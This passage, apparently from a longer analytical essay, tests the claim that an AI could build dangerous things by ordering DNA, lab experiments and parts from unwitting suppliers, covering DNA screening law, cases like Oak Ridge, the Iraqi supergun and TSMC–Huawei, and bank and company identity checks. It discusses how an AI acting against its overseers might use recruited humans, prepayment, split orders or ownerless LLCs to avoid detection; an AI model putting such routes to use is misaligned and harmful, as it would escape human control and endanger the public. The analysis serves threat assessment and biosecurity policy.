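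OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have since run a much larger experiment in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to do cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery taken from living cells. The person Yudkowsky was answering in 1999 had objected that only a living system could produce a long protein. Cell-free synthesis weakens that objection, although cells must still supply the machinery.

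In each round of the experiment, GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients and sent the designs to Ginkgo's machines, which mixed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the results. GPT-5 then analysed the data, suggested explanations and designed the next batch. According to R&D World, the system tested 36,000 reactions in six months, or about 200 a day.

The protein was a standard test case that glows green, so the machines could measure how much they had made from the light. SynBioBeta gives the cost of the ingredients as $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the earlier best of $698. The mixture also produced 27% more protein per litre.

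The paper says the system handled everything from designing the experiments to interpreting them, and R&D World reports "minimal human intervention", but people at the two companies had chosen the goal, the protein and the measure of success, and had built the connection between the model and the laboratory. Ginkgo also provided the robots, and its staff presumably stocked and repaired them. Ginkgo was a partner that knew what the work was for, as Diode Computers was when it made circuit boards for Anthropic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can direct a laboratory, but it provides no evidence about whether a laboratory would accept an unfamiliar AI as a customer.

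OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is the repeated rounds of trying something and learning from the result, and that autonomous laboratories remove that bottleneck. That seems right for a glowing protein, where a machine can score hundreds of attempts a day. It will be less true where an experiment takes weeks or where nobody has an automatic way to measure success.

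OpenAI also has much better models than GPT-5 now, so today's models might have needed fewer attempts. AI design of proteins and other biological molecules has advanced too. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, says that within the past year a University of Cambridge team developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. People still decided what the vaccine should do and arranged for someone to make it.

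### Two checks on a DNA order

Ordering DNA is like ordering a bracket. The customer uploads a sequence, which is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Three letters specify each amino acid in a protein, so an enzyme with 400 amino acids needs 1,200 letters. Software checks whether the company can make the sequence and calculates the price. The company then builds the DNA chemically, checks that the letters are correct, and posts it in a small tube.

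Before making the DNA, a supplier that follows good practice checks the order in two ways. Sequence screening compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. Customer screening looks at who is buying. Some suppliers do the screening themselves, and others pay a specialist company to do it.

According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US rules on customer screening required suppliers to confirm that the person belonged to a genuine institution, had a legitimate need for the DNA and raised no red flags. Suppliers also had to confirm that the institution legally existed and either worked in the life sciences or had some other good use for DNA. For the dairy company, this might mean checking the scientist's work email, the delivery address and what the company does.

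The US health department's guidance also covers transfers after the DNA is first delivered. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from the department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), says that anyone who passes on DNA containing a sequence of concern, including a legitimate laboratory, should verify the next recipient and keep a record of the transfer.

A match in the database doesn't show that a customer has done anything wrong, because researchers developing vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to order such sequences. Someone at the supplier or the screening company therefore has to look at the match and perhaps ask the customer about the project. For higher-risk orders, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) recommends that suppliers verify licences and contact the institution's biosafety officer. The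 supplier can then fill the order, ask for changes, or refuse it and notify the authorities.

This gives a DNA supplier two chances to spot a problem, while the pump company's casting supplier had hardly any. The casting supplier's drawing didn't show what liquid the pump would carry, but a DNA sequence can sometimes reveal a danger before anyone knows the buyer's intentions. However, Zakaria and colleagues report that screening has proved incomplete in tests.

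Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on the spot. The DNA no longer has to be delivered, but a laboratory worker still has to load the chemicals and collect the product. The manufacturer can check the customer at the time of sale but may never see what the customer makes, so only the machine's own software can check each sequence.

### From voluntary practice to law

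DNA companies began screening orders in the late 2000s, before any government told them to. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, set shared rules for its members on what counts as a match, how to follow it up and which records to keep (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium, although China has no national policy on screening.

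In 2010, the US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders, which it updated in 2023. In 2024, it said that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they took about 18 months.

The result, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier has to verify its customers, screen orders through an approved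 system, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

The main change is that suppliers will no longer attest to their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, will set the standards and test whether screening systems meet them. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A benchtop synthesiser will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

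Buyers face penalties too. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their staff order. Yale also had a financial reason to watch Petrone's orders, but it took eight years to act on it.

NTI mainly criticises the policy for covering only people and organisations with federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A certified supplier may well screen all its customers because running one system is simpler, but the policy doesn't require this.

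*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes scientists who gave the policy a qualified welcome. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop synthesisers apply to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back older ones, but don't have to. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural epidemic as well.

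Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the US market. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industries rarely ask for regulation, but a law would make all suppliers bear the screening costs that less careful ones can now avoid.

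Screening is still voluntary in the UK. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the government's science department, DSIT, sets out what is expected of suppliers, users and benchtop machine makers. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reported that ministers were considering changing existing laws to require suppliers to check their customers and report red flags to the authorities.

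The European Commission proposed the strictest of these rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. They would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, regardless of who funds the customer. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could impose large fines. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

| | Main instrument | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
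|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | National policy (2026) | Issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
| UK | Guidance (2024) | Voluntary, with legislation under consideration | Nobody | None |
| EU | Biotech Act | Proposal | All makers and sellers of synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

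For now, screening depends largely on suppliers' willingness to do it. US rules may eventually have effects well beyond the US, because American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think that binding US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, since foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell in the US.

### Screening an experiment

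These rules barely cover what a cloud laboratory does with the DNA. The 2024 framework from OSTP, the White House science office, counted cloud laboratories and contract research organisations as DNA providers only when they made and distributed DNA. Running an experiment on a sample that a customer had sent in did not make a laboratory a provider.

Checking that experiment differs from checking a DNA sequence, which is a fixed string of letters that software can compare with a list of other strings. The meaning of a protocol depends on what is in the tubes. "Mix, keep warm for 30 minutes, measure the colour" could describe the lactase experiment or thousands of others, nearly all of them harmless. A list of forbidden steps would be useless, because biology laboratories use the same steps in their ordinary work.

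A single experiment may not reveal its purpose either. The dairy company might be planning a new kind of milk or checking a complaint about an old one, and the 96 reactions would look the same. To tell which, a reviewer would have to know what the samples were, who sent them and what the customer had done before.

A cloud laboratory keeps the protocol, stock records and results, and often stores the samples itself, whereas a DNA supplier cannot see what happens to its product after shipping it. Protocol screening could combine the laboratory's records. For example, software might compare a customer's description of a sample with how the sample behaved, and refer anything puzzling to a scientist. That scientist would need to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad explanation, and would cost far more than a database search.

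Another approach is to verify customers instead of inspecting their protocols. Zakaria and colleagues discuss one such proposal, "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules, and describe it as promising but at an early stage. It would suit cloud laboratories, which have relatively few customers and tend to deal with them for longer than a shop does. But a real company will pass verification even if its AI agent has started to pursue its own goals.

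Suppliers could also share information about customers. One supplier may refuse an order without any other hearing about it. Companies hesitate to share such information because it may be confidential or expose them to legal risk, so Zakaria and colleagues mention proposals for legal protection and suggest sharing anonymised data. Distrust between the US and China makes it even harder to exchange warnings across borders. The new US policy partly avoids the problem by sending reports to the authorities, who can connect two suspicious orders even if the suppliers don't share information.

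Sharing works better if everyone defines a suspicious order the same way. An international standard for screening DNA orders, ISO 20688-2, was published in 2024, though no country has to adopt it. Several groups are also trying to agree on which sequences should cause concern. There is no comparable standard for protocols.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for DNA suppliers. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep legitimate orders cheap and easy, and to leave anyone with bad intentions unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That uncertainty would weaken Yudkowsky's point about choosing another path, because each new attempt might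 end in a report to the FBI.

### The mail-order route today

Parts of Yudkowsky's route are easier than they were in 2008. DNA companies sell longer sequences, AI models design proteins that work, and cloud laboratories can mix and measure liquids for remote customers. An AI agent used by a biotechnology company could probably order DNA for an ordinary enzyme and have a laboratory test it, with people doing little more than approving the spending and moving tubes.

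The same AI would have a harder time on its own today. In 2008 it needed an email account and some money. A careful supplier now also expects an institution, a plausible reason for the order and a matching delivery address, and may keep the record for years. Pen Yu got past a similar check on biochemicals, but he had helpers at both the supplier and the university.

Yudkowsky's timetable looks much less realistic than the ordering step. He allowed about a week for the whole process, including making a first molecular machine that builds a better one. GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory took six months and 36,000 reactions to make a known process 40% cheaper. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer attempts, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on its needing very few. But nobody has shown that any intelligence could design such a machine correctly without a long series of experiments. If it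 takes thousands, the AI needs a laboratory that will work for it for months, with staff who restock the chemicals and can look at the results.

A biotechnology company's own AI agent would have the best chance of getting that much laboratory time, because the experiments could look like part of the company's research. But the company's staff would also be the people most likely to understand the experiments, and a scientist who found several thousand unexplained reactions on the laboratory's bill would probably want to see the data.

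## Production by people who do not know the purpose

A scientist might ask about several thousand unexplained reactions because experiments are a scientist's own work. Most people who make things for a living have less reason to be curious, as the order for pump housings showed. The ordering claim depends on this also being true when people would refuse to make the item if they knew its purpose, and when a project needs dozens of makers.

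### Why makers seldom know

*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) traces the materials in an ordinary pencil to their sources: cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, and an oil used in the eraser from the Dutch East Indies. By Read's count, millions of people helped make the pencil, including those who grew the loggers' coffee. None of them, including the president of the pencil company, could have made one alone. None did the work because they wanted a pencil, and some had never seen one.

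The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) how people who do not know the purpose of their work manage to cooperate. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of users make do with less, without having to find out whether the cause is a new use for tin or a closed mine. Hayek was most impressed by "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing.

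Hayek's and Read's essays help explain why an order without an explanation doesn't look suspicious, although both men were arguing against central planning and weren't concerned with secrecy. A workshop would probably lose customers to its competitors if it insisted on knowing what every part was for.

Makers can be ignorant of a product's purpose in several ways. A machinist may know one part in detail but not what product it goes into. A company may understand its product but not know who will end up with it, like the contractor that sold interception equipment to a fictitious Navy officer. Makers may also believe a false purpose that the customer gave them.

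The remedies differ too. Even the most careful machinist can't deduce a danger from one harmless-looking bracket. The contractor could have learned the truth by checking the delivery address. People who believe a false account of the purpose may already have seen evidence against it and found an innocent explanation for that evidence.

### Dials at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the US Army's Manhattan Project built a plant called Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to extract the kind of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. About 22,000 people worked there by the summer of 1945. Many of the control panel operators were young women not long out of high school. Supervisors taught them to keep the needles on their dials within a certain range and told them the work would help win the war. Most learned what they had been making when the news of Hiroshima broke on 6 August 1945.

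Their ignorance doesn't seem to have harmed production. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the district, later recalled a contest in which these operators produced more than a team of scientists with doctorates. He thought the scientists lost because they couldn't resist investigating every small movement of the dials.

Other work went better once people knew what it was for. The physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, who did calculations on punched-card machines. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them the purpose, they solved nine in three months, inventing improvements and working through the night. The exact ratio may not mean much, because Feynman was an entertaining storyteller and the group's methods also changed in other ways.

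Feynman also described a visit to Oak Ridge by the physicist Emilio Segrè, who found people moving uranium solution around without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a nuclear reaction. The Army had wanted to keep this from them. The laboratory insisted that the plant's staff could not work safely without an explanation, and Feynman went to give them one.

Oak Ridge shows that thousands of people can run a central part of a weapons programme without knowing it, provided that experts design the task and stay nearby. It is weaker evidence of what a private buyer could achieve, because the government owned the town and employed security officers to watch for loose talk. It could also ask for silence on patriotic grounds, without needing to give workers a detailed false story.

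### Steel tubes for Iraq

In 1988, a company working for Iraq ordered large steel tubes from two British forging firms, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers. The customer described the tubes as parts for a petrochemical project, but they were barrel sections for Iraq's "supergun". The Canadian artillery engineer Gerald Bull had designed the gun with a barrel about 150 metres long and an inside diameter of one metre.

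The forges knew each tube in detail because they had to make it from a drawing. The order puzzled at least one of them, Walter Somers, which consulted a member of parliament, Hal Miller. Miller later told the House of Commons that he had raised the matter with government departments in 1988. The trade department advised that the tubes did not need an export licence, and production continued.

In March 1990 an unknown killer shot Bull in Brussels. The next month, British customs officers seized the last eight sections at Teesport, and officers in other European countries stopped more parts. Most of the British tubes had already reached Iraq, which had assembled a smaller prototype but never finished the full-size gun. United Nations inspectors had the parts destroyed after the 1991 Gulf War. How much managers at the two firms had guessed remained disputed.

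### Machined parts from Malaysia

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold nuclear technology. In 2001 his associate B. S. A. Tahir arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, to machine parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The buyer on paper was a company in Dubai, but the real customer was Libya. According to a report the Malaysian police published in February 2004, the factory's staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

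The network also placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. According to the police, Tinner took back the drawings after use, saying he had to protect trade secrets, and removed his records when he left. The factory's staff could have taken this explanation for ordinary commercial caution, because genuine customers also protect their designs.

The factory sent four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003, authorities acting on American and British intelligence diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts in boxes marked with the Malaysian company's name. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

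The police concluded that the company had not known the purpose. That finding calls for some caution, because the prime minister's son was a major shareholder in the company's parent. But the company put its name on the boxes, which it would have been very unlikely to do if it had known it was supplying a secret nuclear programme.

### Nearly three million chips

The most recent case involves TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry. A foundry makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. US export rules stopped TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei in September 2020. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo that turned out to match those in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor.

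John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department that Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. He took the figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the number of dies at nearly three million, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, a Reuters story. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei received more than 2.9 million, while government officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that the number was more than two million. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that about 80 such dies fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million dies need at least 36,000 wafers.

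Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, as Asia Times reported, and gave TSMC a report in its defence. If Moolenaar's account is right, the false story was close to the truth, because Sophgo was a real chip company with its own AI processors and said most of its staff worked in research and development. Its order for chips was easier to believe than a petrochemical plant's order for tubes as strong as gun barrels. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry, without naming the customer, called it "an old client".

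TSMC's staff knew far more about this product than the Malaysian machinists knew about theirs. According to Data Center Dynamics, TSMC had made the previous chip in the series for Huawei. Heim thought the design alone should have ruled out a customer based in China. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC offers the partial defence that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final user, and that a foundry may be unable to verify a chip's performance independently. US regulators have since told foundries to stop assuming that a customer's stated specifications are correct, as Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag*.

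TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study them, exposed the diversion when it opened a Huawei processor and found a die made by TSMC. Asia Times dates the TechInsights report to 9 October 2024. A Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP that TSMC learned of the problem on 11 October, stopped shipments to the customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities.

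TSMC described its own role more favorably, saying that it had alerted the US government after a customer ordered a chip resembling the 910B. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* places that warning after the TechInsights discovery, but Huawei already had the dies whichever came first.

In January 2025 the US put Sophgo on a trade blacklist, along with PowerAir, a Singapore company that the Taipei Times (2025) describes as another suspected intermediary. TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, because the rules allow a fine of twice the value of the transactions. In August 2026 Moolenaar still described this penalty as potential. Blacklisting a buyer doesn't recover the goods. A year after the discovery, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung,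 SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

### The people who did know

These cases may not support the ordering claim, because each project had people at its centre who knew the purpose and did the work that was hardest to delegate.

| Project | Makers who did not know | People who knew | What the people who knew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Panel operators at Oak Ridge | Senior scientists and officers | Designed the process, trained the operators, built and tested the bomb |
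| Supergun | Workers at British forges | Bull's team and Iraqi officials | Designed the gun, ordered the parts, assembled and tested the prototype |
| Libyan centrifuges | Machinists in Malaysia | Khan's associates and Libyan officials | Supplied the designs, supervised production, tried to assemble the machines |
| Huawei processors | TSMC, by its own account | Huawei and, by Moolenaar's account, Sophgo | Designed the chip, combined the dies with memory, built the final product |

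Much of what these people contributed was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in the early 1970s by following British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no laboratory that got one working from published descriptions alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Sometimes neither side knew which detail had made the laser work.

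Libya's experience was similar on a much larger scale. It had designs, money, crates of parts and dealings with people who had done the work before, but it never got beyond small test arrangements of centrifuges. A lack of skill was not the only cause, because the seizure of the ship and Libya's change of policy cut the project short. Even with a full set of parts, though, much work evidently remains before a plant can run.

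Huawei also lost processors during integration. The Ascend 910C combines two dies with fast memory in one package, so two million dies could make a million processors. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% survived this step, which would leave 750,000. The specialists who did this work knew what they were making.

Tacit knowledge can be bought, so the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. Iraq paid for British forges' skill in handling a huge piece of hot steel, and Huawei paid for TSMC's production skills, as part of the price of what they ordered. Neither buyer needed to have those skills itself. The difficulty comes when a buyer wants something that no supplier has made before, because then nobody has the know-how to sell.

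### An AI as the only one who knows

A supporter of the ordering claim can reply that a capable AI would hold the central knowledge itself. Bull needed a team, and Khan needed Tahir and the Tinners. Any such person can talk, change sides or attract the attention of an intelligence service. Urs Tinner later said he had been working with the CIA. An AI that did the design, answered suppliers' queries and interpreted test results would need fewer people who knew the purpose, or perhaps none.

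Read's claim that no "master mind" does or could direct the making of a pencil is a weaker objection to this than it seems, because an AI would not have to direct the graphite miners. If a machine has 1,000 parts and 950 of them are in catalogues, the market has already organised the production of those 950. The AI has to understand the other 50 and how everything fits together, as a human engineering team does when it designs a new product.

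Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which experts can collect, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or whose skills a factory is wasting. A central planner can't get the second kind from statistics, because statistics leave out the differences that matter. An AI might do better than Hayek's planner, since it could write to every supplier every day and read all the replies, but it would still depend on someone at the supplier noticing the relevant detail and reporting it.

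AI agents already do a good part of the engineering, but Svensson still had to measure components for the synthesiser. Even much better models will need someone or something to take physical measurements before they can learn something that nobody has written down.

People who don't know the purpose could take some of those measurements. Oak Ridge is the best evidence, because its operators ran the separation process from simple instructions. An AI could do the job of the expert they called when a needle wouldn't settle. But the uranium solution shows a limit. If the work is hazardous, a false story has to lead people to take the right precautions, and one invented to hide the purpose may not.

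Final assembly is harder to disguise than machining a part, because the assemblers see more of the product. A section of a gun barrel might pass for a pipe, but the prototype mounted on a hillside would have been hard to pass off as a chemical plant. This difficulty matters less if the finished product has an ordinary, legitimate use. A technician who installs 1,000 servers in a data centre knows what they are and has no reason to object. The reply about AI knowledge is strong for goods like servers, ordinary vehicles or standard industrial robots, because makers and assemblers can understand everything about the product except who will control it and for what purpose.

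For a new machine with one dangerous purpose, the reply depends on an AI being able to guide people through the difficult work of assembling and testing it while they misunderstand what it is. No AI has demonstrated this ability. Diode Computers and Svensson knew what they were building, so their help is weak evidence that an AI could do this.

### Fifty suppliers

Suppose the AI orders those 50 special parts from 50 different suppliers. Each one has a small probability p of noticing that something is wrong. The arithmetic of repeated attempts, which favoured an AI retrying an order, now works against it. If n suppliers notice independently, the chance that at least one does is:

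1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 suppliers and p = 2%, this gives 64%. With p = 0.1%, it gives only 5%. The result is very sensitive to a number that nobody has measured:

| Chance that each supplier notices | 10 suppliers | 50 suppliers | 500 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

A buyer might split a job among more suppliers so that each sees less of it. This helps much only if each supplier's chance of noticing the purpose falls faster than the number of suppliers rises. If one supplier making the whole product would have a 20% chance of noticing, and 50 suppliers sharing the job each have a fiftieth of that chance, 0.4%, then the chance that at least one notices is still 18%, and the split has added 49 deliveries. The chance per supplier could well fall faster than this when a part reveals nothing by itself, as with most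 brackets.

Suppliers also differ in how likely they are to notice the purpose. If 49 makers of ordinary parts each have a 0.1% chance of realising what the machine is, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Adding an assembler who sees the complete machine and has a 50% chance of realising raises the total to 52%. The number of suppliers is therefore less informative than how much the best-placed one sees.

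### When suppliers are not independent

The formula also assumes that suppliers become suspicious independently of one another. In practice the same buyer writes to all of them, probably with the same cover story. If that story is perfect half the time, so that nobody notices anything, and poor the other half, so that each supplier has a 4% chance of noticing, the average chance is still 2%. But the chance that at least one of 50 suppliers notices falls from 64% to about 44%, because several suppliers now tend to notice the same poor story, when one would have been enough.

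Communication between suppliers, however, makes the purpose harder to hide. A forge that makes a tube and a workshop that makes its breech might recognise a gun if they compared drawings, though neither would from its own. Customs officers, banks and intelligence agencies sometimes notice suspicious combinations of orders that suppliers don't. Once one supplier has raised an alarm, investigators can look for other orders with the same payer or delivery address, and may uncover the whole project.

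### From noticing to stopping

A supplier's suspicion affects production only if the supplier acts on it. Walter Somers asked about its tubes in 1988. Its doubt was reasonable and reached the government, but production continued unchanged for almost two years, and customs officers seized the last of the tubes in 1990.

The formula can allow for this. Suppose that each of the 50 suppliers has a 2% chance of noticing, that half of those who notice report it, and that one report in five gets the project stopped. Each supplier then has a 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2% chance of getting the project stopped, and the overall chance that it gets stopped this way falls from 64% to just under 10%. The figures for reporting and response are invented, but the supergun case suggests that they can be low. Suppliers lose a sale if they refuse, may offend an honest customer, and often don't know whom to contact.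 Officials who receive a vague report about steel tubes also have other work to do.

None of the four projects ended because makers worked out the purpose and stopped. The US government disclosed its own secret after Hiroshima, customs officers stopped the last gun parts, intelligence agencies exposed the Malaysian shipments, and a research firm found the TSMC dies. In each case the makers remained ignorant, or at least silent, for one to two years, which would be long enough to buy a large number of servers.

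Like the known frauds, these famous cases are a poor sample for estimating how often a buyer who tries this will succeed. They do show that large numbers of makers can work for a long time without knowing the purpose.

Outsiders who can see the finished goods, or several deliveries at once, may be better placed than any one maker to work out the purpose. TechInsights could take Huawei's processor apart because Huawei had put it into products that others could obtain. A buyer that kept its machines in its own building would avoid that kind of inspection, but people working there would still see them.

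## Identity checks on buyers, companies and bank accounts

The makers in these cases did not know the purpose of their work, but they did know whom to invoice. TSMC had Sophgo, and the Malaysian factory had a company in Dubai. An AI buying for itself would also need a name that suppliers and banks accept. An AI model is not a legal person, so it can't own goods, sign a contract in its own right or be sued for an unpaid bill. It would need a company, or a person willing to act for it, and a few other things that businesses take for granted:

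| What the buyer needs | Who checks | What they mainly want to know |
|---|---|---|
| A company | The company registry | Are the forms complete? |
| A bank or payment account | The bank or payment firm | Who owns and runs the company, and what is the money for? |
| Trade credit | The supplier or its credit insurer | Will the buyer pay? |
| A delivery address | The landlord, supplier and carrier | Who pays the rent, and does the address fit the buyer? |

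In the trials of AI-run shops, people supplied all of this, including Luna's lease and corporate card.

### What a bank asks

Suppose an engineer forms a company to repair pumps and applies for a business account at a US bank.

The bank first asks for the company's formation document and tax number, and the engineer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. It checks the personal details against a passport or driving licence, or against a credit agency's records. Banks that open accounts online often ask for a live photo or video as well. The tax number is also tied to a person, because the US tax authority requires each company to name an individual who is responsible for the company.

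Next, the bank looks for beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, even if the paperwork doesn't name them. US banks generally have to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, and one person who runs it. If a holding company owns half of the repair company, and the engineer's sister owns 60% of the holding company, her share of the repair company is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so the bank needs her details too.

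Software then compares all these names with sanctions lists of people and organisations that the government forbids banks to deal with. Many people share a name, so bank staff spend much of their time dismissing false matches.

The bank also asks what activity to expect. The engineer says that local factories will pay in about $40,000 a month and that $25,000 will go out to suppliers of seals and castings. The bank then monitors the account against this answer. If $300,000 arrives from an unfamiliar foreign company six months later and goes to a server dealer the next day, software will probably flag it and an analyst may ask for the contract. A bank that doesn't believe the explanation can close the account. It can also report the payments to the authorities, but must not tell the customer if it does.

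Identity checks are hard for an AI to pass because it has no face or passport. It could use forgeries, and in 2024 the US Treasury warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated images to get past identity checks. A recruited human is a more serious problem for the bank, because the passport would be genuine and the bank would confirm that its customer exists without learning who gives the customer instructions. After that, the AI would mostly have to keep the account's activity consistent with what the bank was told, which it could probably do better than many small businesses.

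An AI could avoid banks by holding cryptocurrency in a wallet it controls. But most foundries want to be paid by bank transfer, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars normally have to check their customers much as banks do.

### What a supplier asks

Suppose the repair company orders 200 pump housings for $17,000. The casting supplier mostly cares whether it will be paid. If the buyer wants 30 days to pay, the supplier may buy a credit report and call two of the buyer's other suppliers. These checks reveal little about a new company.

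If the housings cost the supplier $13,600 to make, shipping on credit breaks even when the chance of payment is:

13,600 ÷ 17,000 = 80%

If the buyer pays in advance, the supplier makes $3,400 whoever the buyer is, so prepayment can often make up for a new customer's lack of history. The impostors who ordered milk powder needed other companies' names to get credit, but a buyer that can prepay can use its own. Export-control law places further duties on suppliers of sensitive goods, but it seldom covers pump housings.

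### Registers of owners

The supplier could try to find out who owns its customer, but in the US it would probably learn little, because states generally don't ask who owns a new company. Congress tried to fill this gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which made most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their beneficial owners, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete what US persons have already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still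 have to report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, by the law firm Butler Snow, says the rules may change again. Congress has not repealed the act, so a later administration could narrow the exemption.

The change makes little difference to suppliers, since FinCEN's database was never public. Investigators lose more, but they can still ask the company's bank who owns the company, because a separate rule requires the bank to ask about owners.

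In the UK, by contrast, anyone can look up the people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, free of charge. For years the registry, Companies House, largely accepted whatever companies told it, but since November 2025 new directors and major owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had about a year to do the same. A British company also needs at least one human director. EU countries keep ownership registers too, with a similar threshold, but the EU's highest court ended general public access to them in 2022, so a supplier may have to show a legitimate interest to see them. A single EU regulation on these checks is due to apply from July 2027.

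### Companies with nobody in them

These registers are of limited use if a company has no owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that US law already allows this, at least for the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners are called members.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a four-step process for putting a company under the control of software. A founder first forms an LLC as its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, which requires the company to do whatever a particular software system decides. Next, the founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property the system needs, and then resigns. The software can now make contracts and own property through the company, and no member is left to overrule it.

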